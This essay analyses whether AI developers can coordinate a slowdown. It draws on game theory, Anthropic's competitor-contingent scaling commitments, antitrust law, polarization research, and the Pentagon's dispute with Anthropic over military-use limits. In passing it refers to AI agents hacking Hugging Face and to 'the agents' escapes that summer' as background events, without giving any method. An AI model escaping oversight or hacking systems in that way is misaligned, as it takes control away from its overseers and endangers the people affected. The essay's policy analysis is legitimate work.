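The evaluators would reduce secrecy, and could do so before anyone agreed to slow down. The essay presents them as the key to verifying any commitment to slow down.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives a timeline of the replies. The essay appeared at 10 a.m., and an hour later Elon Musk, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

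Four rivals agreeing within nine hours looks like what happens in an assurance game once somebody speaks first, but companies can easily endorse a slowdown without meaning to join it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that plans to go ahead still wants its rivals to wait, so it has good reason to praise a slowdown. The same is true in the assurance game above, where going ahead alone is worth 3 and going ahead together is worth only 2.

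The companies also had unequal reasons to agree. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A slowdown that preserves everyone's position benefits the leader most. The leader may still be sincere, but its enthusiasm is weak evidence of what the others would accept.

Late that night, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to obtain rules that protect the companies they regulate. Refusal would not have proved this, because a company that sincerely preferred joint restraint would also refuse if it thought its rivals too unlikely to join. Accepting would have been more informative, because a company that only wanted to hold its rivals back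 would not slow down alone.

OpenAI and Anthropic both moved toward accepting it. Altman said OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that he did not think the company had to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. OpenAI's second training pause began eight days after the essay, but an accident prompted it. Anthropic's six-week delay came eleven weeks after the essay without any such incident, so it is the better test. Google and xAI signed the White House accord in September, but neither appears to have announced a pause of its own.

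A company in an assurance game could delay training by six weeks without much confidence that its rivals would follow, if delaying alone for that long did it little harm. That is plausible for Anthropic, since the leading American companies are usually a few months apart. But a company in a repeated prisoner's dilemma might also delay to persuade others to begin cooperating, so the delay does not show which game Anthropic is in. In either case, the steps a company can risk taking alone are small compared with what Amodei wants. His September essay discusses gaining an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, while forecasters expected Anthropic's delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

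### Anthropic's competitor-contingent commitments

When Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, it replaced part of it with promises that depend on what competitors do. These are in Appendix A of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on July 8. The two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled and automated research is a plausible cause.

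Anthropic promises that if it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. This resembles the case in which holding back alone is worth 2 rather than 0, and the company can wait without knowing what its rivals will do.

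Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' safety, delaying if necessary, when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a similarly strong argument. This is an assurance game, because Anthropic would rather be safe together with its rivals than go ahead while they wait, but it asks for evidence first. The condition is demanding, since one careless or secretive developer is enough to release Anthropic from the promise.

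In Appendix A, Anthropic also promises to try to match any single competitor's better safeguards, but this promise does not commit it to delay anything.

Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which some rivals have weak safeguards or reveal too little about them. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams cut safety most when the race is close. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, which leaves the decision to its managers, with some checks. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because other companies' systems already pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. If it also judges the industry-wide risk to be high, the report must compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of competitors.

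Promises like these can also produce a deadlock. Suppose two developers in a close race each promise to hold back once they have strong evidence that the other is holding back. Both can go ahead indefinitely without breaking their promises, because neither has promised to hold back first. Anthropic could break the deadlock by committing to restraint regardless of what its rivals do, as it did with the embedded evaluators. It could also promise to pause on a specific date if certain rivals publish the same promise beforehand, but Appendix A names no dates or rivals.

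OpenAI's charter makes an unusual promise for the opposite situation, in which a rival is ahead. If a project that shares its values and cares about safety comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter suggests a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. A runner-up that would rather help the leader than beat it has low enmity, so the leader could be more careful. But the charter doesn't say how OpenAI would decide which projects qualify, and it could easily decide that none do.

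### What antitrust law allows

Competitors could escape a prisoner's dilemma by signing a contract with penalties, but a contract to slow AI development might break American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output without asking whether they did any good. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

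A joint pause closely resembles an agreement to limit output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines four ways to organize a joint pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. In each, a developer pauses work on a model that fails tests for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models.

| Arrangement | How it works | Legal risk |
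|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Companies sign a contract with one another | Considerable; courts may condemn it outright |
| Mutual auditor | Each company separately hires the same auditor and pauses when the auditor reports a failure at any of them | Uncertain; independent, objective tests might bring it under the rule of reason |
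| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None |

Companies therefore face the least legal risk when they hold back without making promises to one another. Appendix A fits this pattern because Anthropic published it unilaterally. A dated offer that named rivals would solve the problem of who moves first, but a rival that accepted it could be entering an agreement. By the same reasoning, Felstead thinks that OpenAI could lawfully decide by itself to stop competing with another project, but that assisting the project would presumably require the other company's consent.

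On September 18, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company over an alleged agreement to slow AI progress, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs trace the agreement mainly to September 12 and argue that slower progress makes paid subscriptions less valuable. To win, they would have to prove an agreement, and courts have refused to infer one merely because competitors behave alike. The companies' uneven conduct since September probably helps their defense. If all four had stopped training on the same day, their rivals would have had better evidence of restraint, but the plaintiffs' case would also have been stronger.

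The September essay asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to allow certain conversations about safety. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The administration called this "moat-digging", meaning that the companies were trying to keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had already given his personal opinion that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both new regulations and an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse".

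Antitrust lawyers have an old reason for this suspicion. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public by encouraging cheap, unsafe work. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited the case as a reason not to let agencies trade competition for other benefits. Another recalled that industries had often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Most of the experts opposed an exemption, but many would welcome guidance from the agencies on what companies may do.

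Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. A 2015 statute lets competitors share information about cybersecurity threats, and another keeps many joint research ventures from being automatically ruled illegal. But Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the statute on research ventures excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not protect a joint pause. He suggests amending it to allow time-limited, transparently reviewed pauses in response to specific dangers.

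Asking the Justice Department for a business review letter would be quicker. The companies would describe a particular scheme, and the department would explain how it views the proposed conduct under the antitrust laws. The department and the FTC could also issue new general guidelines on collaboration between competitors to replace those they withdrew in December 2024. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, so he may be more open to new guidelines than to an exemption.

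## Mutual toleration and polarization

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race includes a number for enmity, and teams cut safety further as it rises. The model doesn't include a cause of enmity. Levitsky and Ziblatt offer an explanation of how enmity arises between political parties, starting with the loss of a norm they call mutual toleration.

Mutual toleration means treating rivals as legitimate competitors whose success one could live with. In his interview with Fitch, Ziblatt described it as accepting them as rivals, "not as enemies or existential threats". Parties that tolerate each other can still compete hard, but the loser has to accept the result.

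Ziblatt also faced the complaint that he had broken the norm himself by calling Donald Trump a threat to democracy. Republicans had said much the same about Barack Obama, but Ziblatt replied that he and Levitsky could cite specific things Trump had said and done, while Obama's accusers could not. On this view, a warning about a rival is compatible with toleration if the facts support it, but each camp usually finds its own evidence convincing.

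### How polarization is supposed to end restraint

Polarization is division into hostile camps, each of which sees the other's success as a grave threat. Levitsky and Ziblatt's argument about it, as they gave it to the Harvard Gazette, has four premises:

1. **The camps divide over identity as well as policy.** Fifty years earlier, both American parties were mostly white and Protestant. By the 2000s they differed by race, religion and culture.
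2. **Each camp comes to find the other's victory intolerable.** In exit polls in 2016, nearly a quarter of Trump's voters considered him unfit for office but still preferred him to the Democrats.
3. **Politicians who fear defeat more are tempted to stop holding back.** Once they treat opponents as enemies, they begin to use every lawful power they have.
4. **The other side responds in kind.** A party that keeps to the norms may look like a sucker, but one that retaliates speeds up the erosion.

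Ziblatt told Fitch that the American parties found it easier to tolerate each other between the 1870s and the 1960s because they kept racial equality largely off the agenda. The politicians who got along were white men, and Black Americans suffered as a result. Ziblatt still thinks the norm of mutual toleration is worth keeping and extending. But good relations between rivals can harm people outside the arrangement, and critics make a similar complaint about AI companies that agree to slow down.

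### Few voters punish their own side

Politicians in a polarized country might still hold back if their own voters would punish them for going too far. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, measured how many voters would do this. In August and September 2018, they asked 1,691 American voters to choose between two imaginary candidates for a state legislature, 16 times each. The candidates had randomly assigned parties, policies and personal details. In many of the pairs, one candidate took an undemocratic position, such as saying that a governor should ignore rulings by judges from the other party.

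Taking an undemocratic position cut a candidate's share of the vote from 50% to 38.3%. In contests with the combinations of party and policy that are common in real elections, the loss was 3.5%. When candidates from different parties competed, 63.1% of voters backed their own party's candidate. That share fell to 54.8% if the candidate was undemocratic, which means about 13% of the candidate's supporters defected. Voters in both parties judged the other side's candidates more harshly than their own. Most voters had correctly identified the same positions as undemocratic one to three weeks earlier, so ignorance doesn't explain this.

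Graham and Svolik's model explains how polarization can have this effect even on people who value democracy. A voter at position x on a policy scale gets the following payoff from a candidate at position c:

−α(x − c)² − wM

Here α is how much the voter cares about policy and w is how much they care about democracy. M is 1 if the candidate is undemocratic and 0 otherwise. If two candidates are a distance d apart, the voters who always choose the more democratic one fall within a band of width w / (αd), centered halfway between the candidates.

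For example, suppose voters are evenly spread along a scale from 0 to 10, with α = 1 and w = 8. If the candidates stand at 4 and 6, everyone between 3 and 7 puts democracy first, which is 40% of voters. If the candidates stand at 1 and 9, only the 10% between 4.5 and 5.5 do. Voters care about democracy as much as before, but they would have to give up more on policy to protect it.

Graham and Svolik found a similar pattern in a real election. The day before Montana's 2017 special congressional election, one of the main candidates assaulted a journalist. Many people had already voted by mail, so the researchers could compare them with people who voted after hearing the news. Only voters in politically moderate precincts punished the candidate by voting across party lines.

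Voters may have reasons other than hostility to accept broken norms. *It's Not Just Trump* found that supporters of both parties back norm violations more when their own president is in office. One possible explanation in the study is that voters are frustrated with a divided government that gets little done.

### Fear that the other side will cheat first

People might also undermine a norm because they expect their opponents to do it first. Braley, Lenz, Adjodah and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*. In a survey of 1,973 Americans, partisans were more willing to subvert democratic norms if they thought the other party's supporters were willing to. In two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 people, the researchers then corrected exaggerated beliefs about the other side's willingness. According to a companion essay, they asked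 each person seven questions about the other side's commitment to democracy and gave the true survey result after each answer. People who received the corrections became more committed to democratic norms and less willing to vote for candidates who break them.

The results fit an assurance game better than the prisoner's dilemma that the companion essay uses as a comparison. These voters changed their minds after hearing good news about their opponents, which suggests that many preferred to keep the norm as long as others did too.

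*Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024) compared this correction with 24 other treatments, chosen from 252 submissions, in an experiment with 32,059 participants. Without treatment, support for undemocratic practices averaged 26.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. Braley's correction lowered it by 5.8 points, more than any other treatment. A video about countries where democracy had collapsed lowered it by 4.7. A campaign ad in which two opposing candidates for governor of Utah promised to accept the election result lowered it by 2.2.

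When Voelkel and colleagues surveyed 8,644 participants about two weeks later, the effects on support for undemocratic practices had shrunk to about 7% of their original size. A single online exercise can therefore show what influences people's views, but it won't change them for long.

Corrections also seem to work better in some settings than in others. Freitag, Kiemes and Wuttke (2025) repeated the experiment in Germany and found that willingness to subvert norms fell from 0.25 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, a slightly larger effect than in the original. But *Citizen Support for Democracy and Undemocratic Practices* (Bordeleau 2025) found that such misperceptions explained little of the support for undemocratic practices in Australia, Canada and Britain. *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support* (Druckman 2023) found no effect when people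 also received competing information, as most people do in everyday politics, where they regularly hear that the other side cheats.

The research subjects most relevant to AI are people who hold power. *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices* (2023) reports an experiment with 534 state legislators. They were less hostile to the other party than the public was, and less supportive of undemocratic practices. But according to an earlier summary of the research, they still vastly overestimated how undemocratic the views of the other party's voters were. Correcting this misperception reduced the legislators' own support for undemocratic practices.

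### Dislike may matter less than fear

Levitsky and Ziblatt's second premise combines dislike of the other side with fear of what it will do. Experiments suggest that the two have different effects. In the megastudy, 23 of the 25 treatments reduced hostility toward the other party, but only six reduced support for undemocratic practices. Academics had predicted a correlation of 0.46 between the two sets of effects, but it was 0.25. In an earlier experiment with 8,385 people, described in Scientific American, thinking of a friend from the other party made participants less hostile but no less willing to accept undemocratic behavior.

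Thinking about common ground with political opponents may do less to build support for democracy in the United States than in some other countries. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* summarizes a 2026 experiment in nine countries, in which some participants had to name three things they had in common with their political opponents. In Britain, Poland, Germany and Sweden, this made participants warmer toward opponents and more supportive of democratic rights, but it barely changed Americans' views on democracy.

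In a megastudy, telling people that their own party would dominate politics for the foreseeable future made them *more* supportive of undemocratic practices. This seems to contradict the third premise, that fear of losing ends restraint, but the treatment changed how likely people thought defeat was, not how bad they thought it would be. Someone who expects to stay in power has less reason to fear retaliation, so the finding fits the logic of the repeated game. A developer with a secure lead might likewise keep restraining itself because doing so doesn't threaten its lead, or abandon restraint because nobody can punish it.

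Another challenge to the polarization account is that leaders can break norms without much public support. Holliday, Iyengar and colleagues (2024), in *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, analyzed answers from 45,095 Americans collected over about a year. No norm violation in the survey had more than 18.5% support, though people overestimated the other party's support for some of them by a factor of four or five. Districts whose members of Congress had voted to overturn the 2020 election were no more supportive of putting party above the Constitution than other districts. If this is right, reassuring the public will not be enough to restrain politicians. The same may be true at AI companies, where executives could break norms even if their engineers are reassured.

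### How developers describe one another

Several leading AI companies began partly as attempts to keep someone else from building advanced AI first. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if people were going to build it anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They and others founded OpenAI that December. In 2016, Musk wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news". The next year, two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create an "AGI dictatorship", and that they also didn't want a structure that would let Musk become a dictator.

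These emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They are better evidence than public insults because their writers were not trying to impress customers. They show that at least some founders really saw a rival's victory as a disaster, as the second premise requires.

The founders then kept splitting up. A group that left OpenAI started Anthropic in 2021, and Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, started xAI in 2023. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 for allegedly abandoning its nonprofit mission, and OpenAI countersued in 2025, accusing him of harassment. In February 2026, Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials that mocked the arrival of ads in chatbots. Altman called the commercials "clearly dishonest" and Anthropic an "authoritarian company". The same month, Musk called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil".

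Other evidence points toward toleration. OpenAI's charter promises to help a sufficiently careful rival that is about to succeed, which would make little sense if OpenAI saw every rival's victory as a catastrophe. Google owns a stake in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so each profits when a competitor does well. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety problems and published the results. Engineers also move between the companies regularly, while party activists rarely switch parties.

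Enmity therefore differs from pair to pair. It is probably highest between Musk and OpenAI and much lower between Google and Anthropic. It also depends on what a company thinks a rival would do with a lead. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it worried about less careful companies. Better safeguards at those companies could reduce that worry, which is about safety, but could not relieve a fear that a rival would use its lead to create a dictatorship.

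Employees and shareholders are a company's nearest equivalents to a party's voters. An engineer who believes that a rival would misuse the technology has a reason to forgive lapses at their own company, just as a partisan forgives an undemocratic candidate. No one seems to have tested this experimentally, but Graham and Svolik's design would be easy to adapt. Engineers could choose between imaginary employers that differ in pay, mission and whether they released a model without finishing its safety tests.

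### Do developers misjudge one another?

Nobody appears to have measured whether AI companies underestimate their rivals' willingness to hold back. The best indirect evidence is the employees' letter of July 2026, which staff at competing companies signed. Before it appeared, an engineer at one company may have had little idea how many people at the others felt the same way, and the signatures showed that at least some did.

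An independent researcher could test this properly with Braley's method, by privately asking senior staff at each company whether they would accept a three-month delay if their competitors did, and what share of their counterparts they think would agree. If the guesses were much lower than the real figures, publishing the results could make restraint easier and would cost almost nothing.

The correction would help only if people were more cooperative than their rivals believed. Suppose 70% of senior staff at a company favored a joint delay and its rivals guessed 30%. Publishing the true figure would reassure the rivals, but they would be wrong to rely on it if the company's chief executive opposed the delay. Executives would also have an incentive to exaggerate their willingness to delay if they knew competitors would read their answers. Voters in a survey of thousands have much less reason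 to exaggerate, because no single answer can influence the other side.

Competing information could be a bigger problem among AI companies than it was in Druckman's experiment. Companies keep their strongest models secret, and each new release makes rivals wonder what else is coming, so one rumor of a secret training run might influence them more than a survey would.

### AI safety as a party issue

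In 2025, AI safety became a more openly political question in Washington. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws. California and New York, both under Democratic governors, were among the states most active in passing them. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of trying to bring in "Woke AI" through Democratic states. In early 2026, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" during its dispute with the Pentagon. Language like this turns a disagreement about testing models into one about identity, which is the first step in Levitsky and Ziblatt's account.

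Campaign money has followed party lines less neatly. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups with more than $100 million to spend. It favors a single national framework over separate state laws. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, a Democrat who had sponsored New York's frontier-AI bill and was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards and is led by a former Republican congressman and a former Democratic one. Both Leading the Future and Public First Action have supported candidates from each party.

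Voters were not far apart either, at least in 2025. The Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In a Gallup survey, 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. The parties differed more on whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Pew found that 54% of Republicans had at least some confidence that it would, compared with 36% of Democrats. These surveys predate the agents' hack of Hugging Face and the calls for a slowdown, so opinion may have changed since.

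In Graham and Svolik's model, voters check their leaders better when disagreements cut across each other than when every issue divides the same two camps. Republicans who fear AI and Democrats who want it to develop faster make it harder to turn AI safety into a test of party loyalty. That could change quickly if party leaders adopt opposite positions and voters follow them, though voters in Holliday and colleagues' data don't always follow their leaders.

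The administration's actions have also not always matched its language. It arranged for the government to vet advanced models before release, and in September 2026 Trump signed an accord with the head of the company he had called radical. That month, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* quoted the vice president's description of the developers.

### The charge of regulatory capture

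Sacks made his best-known accusation in October 2025, after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of what AI was becoming. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The economist George Stigler had set out a theory of regulatory capture in 1971.

Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53, which exempts smaller companies from its strictest requirements. He added that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. The first point is stronger, because a law whose strictest requirements apply to Anthropic but not to small companies is a poor way to keep small companies out. The law could still hinder a company just reaching its revenue threshold, since compliance costs would take up a larger share of that company's revenue than of a much larger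 company's.

The charge applies more strongly to a coordinated slowdown, which can protect the leader's position, than to reporting rules. Newcomers might need government permission to catch up. The companies could also reach an understanding that benefits them but harms smaller developers and customers, much as the old parties' understanding harmed Black Americans.

Whether a company's support for regulation looks self-serving depends on the rules it supports. A compulsory wait that applied only to models that advance the frontier would mainly slow whoever was ahead and give others time to catch up, so a company seeking a monopoly would have little reason to request it. An equal pause for everyone, or a license that only companies with large legal departments could obtain, would be more suspicious. People can judge a proposal this way without knowing why a company supports it, and a company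 that wants protection from competitors may still be right about the danger.

Restraint is also harder when people treat every warning as a bid for profit. If they see a company that asks for rules as scheming and one that opposes them as reckless, a company cannot show good faith by taking either position. Safety advocates create the same problem when they assume that every critic of regulation is working for the industry. A company can best answer such suspicion by accepting a competitive disadvantage, as Anthropic did when it admitted evaluators before its rivals did and when it alone delayed a training run.

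### Hostile rivals and the September agreement

Musk called Anthropic's AI evil, but seven months later he backed Amodei's call to slow down AI, as did Altman and Hassabis. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) described this as a rare moment of agreement between competitors. If hostility ends restraint, these rivals should have been among the least likely to agree to slow down.

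The race model can help explain this. In it, a team's own safe victory is worth 1 to that team, and a rival's is worth 1 − e. Suppose two companies have an even chance of winning if both race or both slow down. If both race, the chance of avoiding disaster is 50%. If both slow down, it is 90%. If one cheats while the other slows down, the cheat is sure to win, and the chance of avoiding disaster is 60%. The table gives a company's expected payoff in each case.

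| | Moderate enmity (e = 0.5) | Extreme enmity (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Both slow down | 0.675 | 0.45 |
| The company cheats and wins | 0.6 | 0.6 |

At either level of enmity, two companies do better if both slow down than if both race. Even bitter enemies should endorse a joint slowdown if it leaves their chances of winning unchanged and makes disaster less likely. But enmity affects whether a company has reason to keep to the agreement once the slowdown begins. With moderate enmity, it does better by complying, while with extreme enmity it does better by cheating, because the rival it hates wins in half of the safe outcomes under the agreement.

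The September statements are therefore only weak evidence against the polarization account. They count against a simple version in which hostile rivals can't agree on anything. But Levitsky and Ziblatt's claim is about whether people hold back when it requires sacrifice, and endorsing a slowdown required very little. TechRadar observed at the time that nobody had named a forthcoming model that would be delayed as a result. Of the four companies, only Anthropic is known to have delayed training since then without an accident to prompt it.

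A shared threat probably did override hostility long enough to produce the statements. The agents' escapes that summer had made the danger concrete for every company. In the megastudy, too, a video reminding people what collapse looks like was one of the most effective ways to strengthen support for democratic rules. But it also raised support for partisan violence by 2.3 points, mainly because of the most conservative Republicans, so a frightening message can convince some people that they have to win.

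Amodei's proposal put outside evaluators first, so it did not depend on the companies trusting each other. If the evaluators can detect cheating early enough, a company that dislikes its competitors may still keep to an agreement. Without evaluators, the two companies most hostile to each other are the most likely to break it. Musk and Altman, for example, have been in court with each other since 2024.

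## Hardball and the limits on military use

In *How Democracies Die*, Levitsky and Ziblatt describe how polarization ends with politicians using every lawful power they have. The legal scholar Mark Tushnet had named such moves fourteen years earlier in *Constitutional Hardball* (2004), which gives them three characteristics. Lawyers can defend the move under standard doctrine, though sometimes only barely. The move conflicts with settled understandings that lie beneath the written constitution, which Tushnet calls "'go without saying' assumptions" (quoted on the legal review site Jotwell). And the stakes are extremely high, namely control of the national government. Outside constitutional politics, hardball can mean any lawful move that breaks an unwritten limit to gain an advantage.

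### The Garland seat and what followed

Justice Antonin Scalia died in February 2016, and the next month President Obama nominated Merrick Garland, an appeals judge, to replace him on the Supreme Court. The Republicans who controlled the Senate refused to hold a hearing or a vote, arguing that voters should choose the next president first. The Constitution gives the Senate the power to approve judges but sets no deadline, so the refusal was defensible. *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball*, a 2018 essay by the law professors Joseph Fishkin and David Pozen, calls the refusal "arguably unprecedented". After Donald Trump won the election, the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, said the public would not tolerate Democratic efforts to block the new president's choice.

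Democrats then filibustered Trump's nominee, Neil Gorsuch, and in April 2017 Republicans abolished the filibuster for Supreme Court nominations. They could point out that Democrats had done the same for lower courts in 2013. By October 2018, as Pozen (2018) noted, liberal commentators were considering adding seats to the Court. Two years later, Republicans confirmed Amy Coney Barrett eight days before a presidential election, violating the principle they had used against Garland.

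One breach makes another more likely because the injured side stops expecting restraint in return and has a precedent to cite. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of retaliation protects a norm. But a political party often has to retaliate with a different power from the one its opponents used. Nobody can say how many new seats on the Court would equal one blocked nominee, so each side tends to see its own reply as fair and the other's as an escalation.

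One side may play harder than the other. Fishkin and Pozen argue that since at least the mid-1990s, Republican officeholders have been more likely than Democrats to strain unwritten norms. Fishkin (2020) writes in *Narrative Hardball* that Democrats usually responded, but with much less aggressive moves. Bernstein (2018), in *Constitutional Hardball Yes, Asymmetric Not So Much*, accepts that Republicans increasingly played hardball but doubts that they did so more than Democrats. He questions whether the government shutdowns under Clinton and Obama are good examples of Republican hardball.

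Pozen (2019) proposes ending such spirals with "anti-hardball", or giving the contested power to a neutral body. His example is the drawing of electoral districts, which most countries leave to people outside the legislature. In 2025, Texas Republicans redrew their state's congressional map mid-decade to gain up to five seats. California's voters matched this by suspending the map drawn by their independent commission, the kind of body Pozen recommends, so that Democrats could gain about as many.

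A company in a dispute with its government can sue, but it cannot respond in kind by passing laws or cancelling anyone's contracts. In early 2026, the US government used its powers against Anthropic over a kind of restraint that most of the company's rivals had already relaxed.

### How the limits on military use began and shrank

Google's limits on military use began with a staff protest in 2018, when thousands of employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Defense Department program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract, and that June it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. The work was lawful, the Pentagon would have paid for it, and the staff expected Google to refuse, so the decision counts as forbearance.

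OpenAI's usage policy once banned all "military and warfare" uses. In January 2024, it removed those words but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. Google deleted its promises on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, when Demis Hassabis and a colleague wrote that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI. By July, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each had a Defense Department agreement worth up to $200 million. Each company that relaxed its rule made other companies' rules more costly to keep and less effective, because the military could buy elsewhere.

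| Developer | Earlier limit | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms (2018) | A general promise to respect international law and human rights (2025) |
| OpenAI | No military or warfare uses (until January 2024) | "All lawful purposes" on classified networks, with clauses on surveillance and human control (2026) |
| Meta | No military use of its Llama models | An exception for US national-security agencies (November 2024), which it later extended to allies |
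| Anthropic | A longer list of banned uses | Two banned uses: lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans |
| xAI | No well-known public limit | "All lawful uses" for classified work (2026) |
| DeepSeek | No military use "in any way", in the license for its main 2024 models | A standard open license that sets no limits on use (from January 2025) |

Most of these companies no longer refuse the military as a customer. They limit only particular uses, if they set any limits at all.

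### The two uses in dispute

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of stopping uses that broke these terms.

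In the fall of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. It objected to mass surveillance because AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address.

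In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts. Officials rejected the two limits, but a Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to the Maryland radio station WFMD. If that was true, the dispute was mainly about who decides how the military may use AI.

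At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop other agencies and military contractors from working with it. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Claude essential to national security and compel Anthropic to supply it without restrictions. Dario Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

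The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for some. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even unrelated business. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks.

On March 2, Under Secretary Emil Michael signed the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. The formal notice reached Anthropic on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

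### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth had relied on two statutes that different courts review, so Anthropic sued twice. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. The 2010 statute before her concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a military system. Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition and that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all dealings with the company. She also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticizing them. Michael's memo had said the risk grew when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

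The other statute, from 2018, has a broader definition, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review its use. On September 25, that court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, since the definition depends on what a company does and not why, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

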